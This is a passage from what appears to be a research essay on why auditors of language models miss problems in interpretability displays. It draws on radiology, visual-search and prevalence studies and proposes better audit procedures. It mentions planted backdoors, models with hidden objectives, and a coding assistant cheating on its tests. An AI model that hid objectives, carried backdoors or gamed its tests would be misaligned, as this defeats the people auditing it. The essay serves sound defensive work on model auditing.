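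*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that should catch labels like this one. The model that writes the label is given up to ten of the strongest examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then uses the label to pick out up to 50 active excerpts, drawn from all four quarters, from a mix that includes inactive ones. Some inactive excerpts are random, and others are harder to exclude because they activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. Random text alone would rarely expose a label that is slightly too broad, since almost any label about lying correctly excludes a cake recipe.

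### A label that promises too much

A feature can also stay inactive on texts that match its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated the feature, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth.

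To check whether the new texts that failed to activate the feature were just poor imitations, human annotators compared some of them with the original examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated the feature. This suggests that most of the failures were due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

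A feature can stay inactive even when the concept it is labelled with is present. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature is active instead of the general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if there is a separate feature for algebra. An auditor who sees no activity from a feature labelled "harmful requests" therefore cannot conclude that the model did not represent a request as harmful.

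Only about 6 per cent of the features were unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost four fifths of their initial sample of 10,000. They dropped any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened. A feature for a backdoor's trigger would presumably be very rare in ordinary text, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of feature an auditor most wants to find.

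### When the evidence is not in the display

When an auditor reports nothing, the display may have lacked the evidence, or the auditor may have overlooked it. More careful reading helps only in the second case. To tell the two apart, researchers can ask someone who knows the answer whether the display contains it, a kind of check used in *AuditBench*. Radiologists face a similar question when they review a missed cancer, as the next section describes.

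Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied both the displays and their readers. They trained image classifiers to rely on spurious cues, which are signals that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. One model estimated bone age from X-rays of hands and learned to associate a hospital's tag with children before puberty. Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three displays:

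| Display | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of influential pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for how much named concepts matter | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The numbers are median ratings. Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever display they saw. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected it. But the warning lowered this group's ratings of the sound and faulty models equally, by one point each. This looks more like a stricter criterion than better discrimination, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure. Among participants who saw no display, the warning lowered only the sound model's rating.

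The researchers' analysis suggests why unknown cues are hard to find. A heat map can highlight the hospital's tag only on an image that has the tag, so an auditor must first choose such an image. The concept method tests only concepts that somebody thinks to name. When the researchers left the spurious cue off the list, they could not statistically distinguish the faulty model's concept scores from a sound model's. A blurred background was hard to detect even when they knew to look for it. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not rely on it, which would cause false alarms.

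*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some of them may reveal unknown cues. If so, more displays may contain the evidence than Adebayo and colleagues thought, but a person would still have to notice it.

Some displays don't need a suitable input because they create one. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier, one of which made it label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. Nine tools synthesised or assembled images meant to reveal the triggers, and 100 people per tool tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and people using any single tool were right no more than 50 per cent of the time on average. Another 100 people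 saw the output of all nine tools and did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

No tool worked for the triggers that changed the style of a whole picture, for example by giving it the texture of elephant skin. Images made for the model's inner neurons were less useful than images made for its output. Casper and colleagues think this is partly because the inner neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger, which distracted people. The accuracy figures don't show whether a tool failed to reproduce a trigger or people failed to recognise it. Real audits are harder than this test because auditors don't have a list of eight possible triggers.

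The researchers tested 16 heat-map methods without human readers by measuring how well each map marked the trigger's position in images that contained it. Most methods did not clearly outperform a simple edge-finding program, so even a perfect reader would have learned little from their maps.

### When the evidence is there and people don't use it

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images of birds against the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest, so that it learned to recognise the backgrounds. Heat maps of what influenced the classifier showed this clearly. Their similarity to a map of the background's influence was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical.

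The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. On the same kind of five-point scale, the median ratings for a model that relied on backgrounds were 2, 2 and 3 with three types of heat map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heat map for the model that relied on backgrounds had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but many were unsure what to conclude from this, and some still recommended the model. They rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A model with a hidden problem gives normal answers most of the time, so auditors often won't have wrong answers to help them.

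Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that a display of how a model works can distract people from the model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone saw a description of each apartment and the model's predicted price, but only some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom. One apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the model's prediction for it was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than those who could not, even though the formula showed why it was wrong.

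A second experiment with lower prices produced the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, the disadvantage reappeared, but it essentially disappeared among participants who saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the disadvantage to information overload, though in the first two experiments participants may also have stuck too closely to their own guesses of what the model would predict.

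The red message is hard to reproduce in an audit, because somebody would have to know which cases are unusual. More easily, auditors could write down which topics they expect to be active before opening a feature list, so that an unexpected entry stands out. Nobody appears to have tested this with activation displays, and the formula in these experiments had at most eight terms, far fewer than the entries on a typical feature list.

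### Testing a display before relying on it

Interpretability researchers increasingly test displays with AI models instead of people, mostly to save money. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their test with people on the roughly 7,000 units of one small image model would cost about $25,000. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) instead has GPT-5.6 Terra choose between 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of dataset and image encoder. In *C²R* (2026), three people used feature labels to make 450 predictions each, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.3 per cent of the time. An AI judge is probably good enough to find bad labels in bulk.

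Using a judge that reads one label and one text is a poor substitute for testing the whole display with people, because the judge doesn't have to pick out an entry from hundreds, decide whether it matters, or stay careful after many harmless cases. Huang and colleagues note that earlier kinds of explanation often had a negligible effect on people's performance or over-reliance on a model, even when the explanations changed how much people trusted it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

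Designers should therefore test a display before an audit relies on it, using both models with planted problems and models known to be sound. Someone who knows the answers should first check which displays contain the evidence. People similar to the real auditors should then read the displays without knowing the answers, while a comparison group works without the display. If the informed reader can't find the evidence, the designers need a different display or better inputs. If the informed reader finds it but the others don't, the designers should change how the display presents it or how auditors work, then repeat the test with new cases.

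## Why do experts miss abnormalities that are in plain view?

Radiologists sort their mistakes into perceptual errors, where they did not notice an abnormality visible on the image, and cognitive errors, where they noticed it but misjudged what it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts perceptual errors at 60 to 80 per cent of the total, a range taken from an earlier review. The proportion seems to vary little between hospitals or types of scan.

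Brady also summarises 1,269 errors that radiologists at a US Army medical centre discussed at case conferences over eight years. In 42 per cent, the radiologist failed to report a visible abnormality, and in 9 per cent the radiologist saw the abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause. Another 7 per cent involved findings outside the area of interest, many of them on the first or last image of a scan.

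The two kinds of error need different remedies. Teaching radiologists more about cancer won't help them with a shadow they never noticed. But an error counts as perceptual only if someone decides afterwards that the abnormality was visible, and that judgment is partly subjective.

### Visible in retrospect

The share of missed cancers that reviewers can see on earlier images depends heavily on whether they know how the case ended, and they often do. *Why we still miss breast cancers* states that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images, and counts these as true perceptual errors. In a study that Brady cites, reviewers reread the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41 per cent when they did not know the outcome and in 75 per cent when they did. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency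 of people who know an outcome to overestimate how well they would have predicted it.

Vandendaele, Jidkova and colleagues (2022), in *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, measured how later information changed one experienced radiologist's reading of old mammograms. The radiologist reviewed 210 mammograms that the Flemish screening programme had read as negative, all from women whose cancer the programme found at a later screening. With only the old images, the radiologist rated 24 as probably malignant. With the later images alongside, 25 of the old ones (11.9 per cent) seemed to show a clearly visible tumour. Once the radiologist also knew each tumour's position, size and type, the number rose to 39 (18.6 per cent). Even the first reading differed from ordinary screening, because a batch of difficult cases probably made the radiologist more alert.

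A fairer review hides the missed cases among clean ones. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, three radiologists reread the mammograms of women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study that mixed such cases into routine screening. Reviewers who did not know the cases were there classified fewer of them as positive than reviewers who did. Some cancers are not visible to anyone. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists reread 110 clean examinations of women who later turned out to have cancer. All five considered 53 of them normal when they did not know the outcome.

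Auditors will face the same question when a model they passed turns out to have a problem. Somebody will reopen the saved displays, find a feature that fits the problem, and wonder how anyone overlooked it. To judge fairly whether the auditors should have noticed it, new readers would need to see those displays mixed with displays from sound models, without knowing which were which.

### Three ways to miss a nodule

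A radiologist's report can reveal that they missed something, but not how. In the 1970s, Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancer. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe how they divided the misses:

| Class of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
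|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never settled on the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Settled on or near the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision error | Stayed longer than that, but the radiologist did not report the nodule | About 45% |

"Near" meant within 2.8 degrees of visual angle, or about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. By this measure, the radiologists had looked at 70 per cent of the nodules they missed.

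Search and recognition errors are both perceptual, and here they add up to 55 per cent, slightly below Brady's range. One likely reason is that reviewers without eye tracking mistake some decision errors for perceptual ones. If a radiologist studies a shadow for two seconds, decides it is a blood vessel and doesn't mention it, the report reads as if they had never noticed it.

The boundary between recognition and decision errors is the weakest part of this scheme. It depends on a single cut-off for looking time, and some researchers have used 1,000 milliseconds instead of 600. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so any single cut-off will misclassify some misses. A long look doesn't prove recognition, because people also look longer at things they cannot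 make out. Brunyé and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists spent longer on harmless spots that they wrongly reported than on real nodules that they reported correctly.

According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, radiologists in one study who looked at a nodule but missed it had looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average. That is far longer than either cut-off, but it doesn't show what the radiologists were thinking. Other researchers had radiologists describe their search aloud. Adamo and colleagues report that this method attributed fewer misses to errors of decision and more to errors of recognition than a cut-off did.

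It can also be hard to tell whether a radiologist looked at a nodule, because people see some detail around the point where their eyes rest. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite an experiment in which detection fell by half when the nodule was five degrees from that point. The number of search errors therefore depends partly on how close to that point a nodule must be for researchers to count it as looked at.

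The share of each type of error also varies with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* covers scans that readers scroll through as a stack of images. It reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with such scans, and almost no search errors when radiologists inspected the colon in a simulated fly-through. Auditors' misses may therefore divide quite differently from 30, 25 and 45 per cent.

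### A breast mass in a lung scan

An incidental finding is an abnormality that was not the reason for the scan. Radiologists are supposed to report important incidental findings, but they can miss even large ones while concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least three millimetres on a series of chest scans. The last scan also contained enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. The researchers then asked directly whether that scan had shown signs of either. Thirty-three radiologists (66 per cent) had missed the mass and 15 (30 per cent) had missed the lymph nodes. The true rates may be slightly higher, because a few who said yes had just denied noticing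 any other medically relevant findings. The mass may have been harder to notice than the lymph nodes because it lay outside the chest wall, where there are no lung nodules to look for.

Experience did not help the radiologists notice the mass. Those who noticed it averaged 12.8 years' experience, compared with 12.1 for those who missed it, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the rest. The evidence that experience made no difference is moderate, as the data were about three times as likely if experience makes no difference as if it does.

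Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a broader instruction to mark on a checklist every abnormality present. Only one (3 per cent) missed the mass and three (10 per cent) missed the lymph nodes. But the checklist named both, so we cannot tell how many radiologists would have found them if asked to look for anything unusual. Both studies also relied on a single abnormal scan, and the radiologists knew that no patient's health depended on their answers.

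In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 articles and concluded that most do not clearly separate inattentional blindness from other causes of error. One of their objections to the breast-mass study is that a radiologist who noticed the lymph nodes might then have looked for other problems. They also consider the evidence on expertise mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58 per cent of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33 per cent of experienced officers. Hults and colleagues suggest that experience may help by changing what people expect to see, without making them better at noticing what they don't expect.

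People can look directly at something without noticing it. In the best-known study of this, 20 of 24 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted into the scan. Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists' eyes rested on the gorilla for 329 milliseconds on average, so most of these misses appear to be recognition errors.

People also overlook things in text, which is closer to what auditors read. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each. One report contained an out-of-place sentence in the middle of a passage about bones. 75 per cent of the physicians noticed the sentence when it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, but only 21.7 per cent did when it was a normal result from an eye examination. The researchers did not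 ask about the sentence directly, so some physicians may have noticed it without mentioning it.

This fits Karvonen and colleagues' view that planted problems stand out more than natural ones. A feature about reward models has nothing to do with a conversation about soup, so it is like the line from *Doctor Who*. When a coding assistant cheats on its tests, the evidence may be a feature about software testing, which is more like the eye examination.

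### Loosely defined targets

Auditors usually know roughly what they are looking for, such as deception or a backdoor, but not exactly how it will appear. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, recreated this problem in the laboratory with people who had no medical training. Twelve participants memorised three specific pictures, such as a certain rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture. They then searched displays of up to 16 objects for any of these targets. They missed 9 per cent of the specific targets and 27 per cent of the category targets. In a second experiment, only one target in five belonged to a category, and the miss rates were 5 and 37.5 per cent respectively. Part of that difference is due to rarity, which the next section covers.

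Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience how long to search before giving up. Specific pictures are quick to find, so people who get used to finding them may stop before they find a target defined only by its category, which takes longer.

A follow-up tested three remedies on the same task. The first was a reminder: after roughly every ten displays, participants saw one with a single object marked and had to say whether it was a target. They were right 98 per cent of the time, but still missed about 30 per cent of category targets when they searched for themselves. They evidently knew the categories, so few of these misses can have been decision errors.

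The researchers next asked for two answers per display, one about the specific targets and then one about the categories. Participants still missed 35 per cent of category targets. They gave the first answer in a little over two seconds and the second in only about one, so they hardly searched again.

Only a checklist clearly helped. Participants had to answer yes or no for each of the six targets on every display, and they missed about 18 per cent of category targets. Wolfe and colleagues had found a miss rate of 36.6 per cent with the same mix of targets and no checklist. But each display took about 8.5 seconds with the checklist, compared with roughly three when participants gave two answers, partly because they had to click more boxes.

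### Skipped, skimmed or explained away

The three classes of miss have close equivalents in an audit, and each needs its own remedy:

| Class of miss | What the auditor did | What a log would contain | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never opened the feature | No record of opening it | A better order of entries, and a reminder of strong ones still unopened |
| Recognition error | Opened it and skimmed the examples | A few seconds of viewing | A slower second look, or a checklist |
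| Decision error | Read it and explained it away | A long viewing and a harmless explanation | An experiment on the model, or a second opinion |

In the hidden-objective game, the auditors who searched for coded messages in the model's atomic numbers made a decision error, because they noticed the symptom but misinterpreted it. Team 3's failure to notice the references to reward-model biases in its samples is harder to classify. Without a record of what the team read and for how long, we can't tell whether it needed to read the samples in a better order, spend more time on them or interpret them differently.

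Audit software should therefore log which entries appeared on the screen, which ones the auditor opened, and for how long, because auditors can't reliably remember this. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

Logging an audit is easier than tracking eyes, because the auditor has to click to open an entry. But viewing time is still ambiguous, since an entry may stay open while the auditor reads it carefully or answers an email. The 600-millisecond cut-off is also useless here, because nobody can read a page of example texts that quickly. Designers could set a better one by planting problematic features and comparing how long auditors spend on those they report and those they miss. Auditors should also write a brief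 reason whenever they dismiss an entry after reading it. Like the radiologists' spoken reports, these notes would help separate decision errors from recognition errors.

The log could also guide a second look at entries the auditor studied for a long time and then dismissed. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that radiologists' performance improved by 16 per cent when they reread images with feedback on where they had looked longest. But Wu and Wolfe cite other experiments in which feedback on eye movements did not help, so designers should test the feature before relying on it.

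Requiring auditors to open every entry would be a mistake. Experts save time by knowing what to skip, though they miss some abnormalities as a result. In a study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26 per cent of the lung on average, and the part they searched contained 75 per cent of the nodules.

A checklist of named threats should help most with skimmed entries, provided that the auditor looks again for each question instead of answering from memory. It is unlikely to correct a decision error, because an auditor who has already explained a feature away will probably answer "no" to the question about it. It also can't include a threat that nobody has thought of, and it may not help when a model has several problems, as a later section explains.

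To catch threats that are not on the list, auditors should make one pass for anything odd before they search for the named ones. They could study the display for a fixed time before reading the list and write down whatever seems out of place. If this open-ended pass came second, they might rush it, as the participants did when they answered the question about categories second. Some clinicians say they already look at an image this way before checking why the patient needed it. However, nobody appears to have tested this order in radiology or in audits.

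Much of what appears on an activation display looks odd, so an open-ended pass will produce false leads, and auditors should treat its results as hypotheses to test. It may also miss problems that fit the subject of the conversation, just as most of the physicians missed the eye examination. Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by people with different expectations or goals. In an audit, one person could work from the list of threats while another, who has not seen the list, looks for anything the model's task does not explain.

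## Are problems missed more often when they are rare?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed it in a simulation of airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

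People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players found these 30 items on 27 per cent of their appearances, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. The two groups contained different objects, so the rarest ones may also have been harder to recognise. Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any single sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, an auditor may rarely encounter a particular kind of backdoor even if many models have some flaw.

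### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists spend their careers looking for rare things, so their training might protect them from missing more problems when problems are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested this at a large academic hospital. The researchers chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and gave them fictitious names and record numbers. They added these to the hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience read the mammograms. Each test case went to only one radiologist, who learned it was a test only when trying to enter a final abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported recognising a test case as unusual.

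Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time, half the cases they read contained cancer.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability, d' | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. At least one of the six laboratory readers found each of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, and all six found the same seven. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out cases that a laboratory reader had already seen in the clinic.

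The last two rows apply the formulas from the first section to these percentages. The criterion moved from slightly strict to slightly lax, as in other studies of rare targets. But d' was also lower in the clinic, and a change in willingness to report would not lower it. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory d' of 1.8 and only become strict enough to miss 30 per cent of the cancers, they would have reported about 10 per cent of the normal cases instead of 20 per cent.

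That discrepancy amounts to only five mammograms. By a rough calculation, the gap in d' is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, while the gap in the criterion, c, is about three. The data are therefore good evidence that the criterion moved, but they leave it unclear whether anything else did.

It is hard to know whether prevalence caused the difference in misses between the clinic and the laboratory. Reporting a case in the clinic would normally mean calling a woman back for tests. Reporting one in the laboratory had no consequences for anyone, which could have made radiologists readier to report cases there, whatever the prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed fewer cases there. Their reply addresses effort but not the difference in consequences.

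A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of the women they screened had cancer, and a laboratory version in which 1 per cent of mammograms showed cancer would require thousands of normal ones.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory that they had previously read in the clinic, as part of a set with extra cancers. On average, they had done significantly better in the clinic. This makes it less likely that the laboratory alone explains the higher d' in the table. It is also evidence against the idea that rarity makes radiologists worse overall, because cancers were rare in the clinic.

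### A list that was half cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a much larger change. The study used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. The original screening decisions were on record. Three other radiologists then read the mammograms, two to each case, without being told how many were from women with cancer. A pair discussed any case that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later they read the mammograms again with an AI program that scored each case from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious places.

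| | Original screening | Half-cancer list | Half-cancer list with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| False alarms among 379 healthy women | 6 | 124 | 53 |
| d' | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.93 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

The researchers think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and, without intending to, became more willing to report it. Prevalence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The original readers were different people and, unlike the later readers, could see biopsy histories and any symptoms the woman had mentioned. As in the American study, the later readings had no consequences for patients. Two of the three readers also co-wrote the paper, although it states that the readers did not know the proportion of cancers.

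In this study d' was higher when cancer was rare, the reverse of the American result. This may partly be an artefact of the formula for d', which assumes that the bell curves for clean cases and targets are equally wide. If cancers vary more than healthy breasts in how suspicious they look, the same reader will get a higher d' with a stricter cut-off. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, proposed this explanation after surveying 12 studies of lung cancer detection. In those studies d' fell from 3.9 at the lowest prevalence, 0.9 cancers per 1,000 cases, to 1.4 at the highest, 476 per 1,000.

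Kundel's explanation works only if the curve for clean cases is about 0.6 times as wide as the curve for cancers. With those widths, the Swedish readers' extra false alarms should have come with a sensitivity of about 90 per cent. Their sensitivity was 81 per cent, so they were probably somewhat worse than the original screeners at telling cancers from clean cases, perhaps because they had less information.

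The AI advice made the readers more reluctant again to call a case suspicious. Earlier work had set the program's cut-off to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. On its own, the program flagged 69 per cent of the cancers and passed 96 per cent of the healthy women. With its advice, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it and missed 39 that they had found, a net loss of 23. They also raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The individual readers changed their minds 174 times after seeing the advice. Of those changes, 168 were from suspicious to clean, and 57 of the 168 were wrong.

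Readers rarely deferred to the program when they had rated a case highly suspicious, and deferred more often on subtle signs such as distorted tissue. Overall, they discriminated better with the program than without it, though practice may explain part of the improvement because the session with AI always came second. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that a program's cut-off for calling a case suspicious can shift the cut-off of the people who use it. An AI agent that rarely calls anything suspicious could have the same effect on auditors.

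### Studies that found no loss of accuracy

Some researchers have looked for a prevalence effect in radiologists and found none, at least in accuracy. They usually measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers rate how suspicious each case is, and researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the chance that a random case with a target gets a higher rating than a random clean case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. If the bell curves are equally wide, a d' of 1.4 corresponds to an area of 0.84 and a d' of 1.8 to an area of 0.90.

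Gur and colleagues (2003) varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no change in the area under the ROC curve. But that area doesn't depend on where a reader sets the cut-off for calling a case abnormal, so it can stay the same while the number of misses doubles. According to Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, Gur's group reanalysed its data in 2008 and found that radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as they would if the cut-off had moved.

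Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, varied only how many abnormal images radiologists expected to see. Twenty-two radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, and 15 of the X-rays showed lung lesions. One group was told to expect 9 abnormal images in one reading and 15 in the other, a second group was told 15 and 22, and a third was told 15 for one reading and given no number for the other. The ROC analysis showed no significant effect of expectation, but the radiologists spent longer on each image and moved their eyes more when they expected more abnormal images.

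These results are weak evidence about rare targets, because the radiologists were never told a proportion lower than 9 in 30, or 30 per cent. The real proportion was also always a half, and the radiologists could see that as they read.

Other work suggests that expectations change radiologists' criterion for reporting a finding. *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior* reports that radiologists who expected more disease looked longer at normal images, and that one of the three groups also gave normal images higher confidence ratings. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that made cancer seem more or less likely. As the title indicates, histories that raised their expectations led them to report too much.

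The most complete summary, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), pooled 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1 to 30 per cent) and medium prevalence (40 to 60 per cent) from 29 publications. People were stricter about reporting a target at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in d' was 0.13 standard deviations and could have been zero. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

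The true shift in criterion may be smaller than reported. The smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results more readily, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, rarity appears to affect people's willingness to report a target much more than their ability to recognise one.

### How rarity leads to misses

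A person searching a display has to decide whether each item is a target and when to stop searching. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence to call something a target and give up sooner on displays that contain no target.

The first change produces what the previous section called decision errors, and the second produces search errors. An auditor affected by the first would open the feature about reward models and dismiss it as incidental. One affected by the second would stop at entry 60 of a list when the feature was at entry 190. A log of opened entries could distinguish the two, but the totals alone cannot, because an auditor who stops early misses targets and also has fewer chances to raise false alarms.

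Mind wandering may be a third cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls online, with a target in either 10 or 50 per cent of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and on displays with a target, their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the researchers took mind wandering into account, prevalence did little to improve most of their predictions of who would miss a target.

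Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, since some of their analyses favoured that account only narrowly. It also fits poorly with the established finding that rarity normally makes people quicker to declare a display empty, because people whose minds had wandered took longer. The same person could miss some targets through haste and, at other times, miss others through mind wandering.

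Habit may contribute too. Someone who presses the "nothing here" key hundreds of times in a row can press it before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as an important cause in some circumstances. Audit software could easily guard against it by letting auditors reopen the last few entries they closed.

### Feedback can make it worse

When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one, and telling them after every display whether they were right increases that reluctance. In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues pooled, this shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger with such feedback than without any. Most of the feedback confirms that the searcher was right to report nothing, which makes the rarity of targets hard to ignore.

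Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous things one at a time may even become laxer when one category becomes rare, and begin to include milder examples in it. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. Researchers have seen it mainly in sorting tasks. In search tasks, a lack of feedback usually just weakens the shift towards strictness. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues report that both experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells became stricter with feedback when those cells were rare, and did not reliably change without it.

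Auditors often learn of their false alarms but almost never of their misses. When they follow up a suspicious feature with an experiment, they usually find that the suspicion was unjustified, but they get no feedback on the features they pass. This should make them more reluctant to flag features, though nobody seems to have tested it. With labels such as "deceptive", which have no sharp boundary, auditors may instead start to flag more. An auditor who has seen no serious deception for weeks may start to count politeness as deception.

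### The best cut-off for a rare target

Becoming stricter when targets are rare is often sensible. Signal detection theory gives the cut-off that minimises the total cost of mistakes. As before, impressions of suspiciousness follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d' apart. If x is a case's position relative to the midpoint, an impression of x is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a case with a target as from a clean one. Reporting pays when the expected cost of passing the case exceeds the expected cost of reporting it. If p is the prevalence, this happens above

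c* = (1/d') × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

Take a skilled reader with a d' of 2. If half the cases contain a target and the two mistakes cost the same, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the best cut-off is 0. The reader then misses 16 per cent of targets. If prevalence drops to 1 per cent and the costs stay equal, the best cut-off rises to ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. In 10,000 cases, of which 100 contain a target, the two cut-offs give these results:

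| Cut-off | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| 0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |

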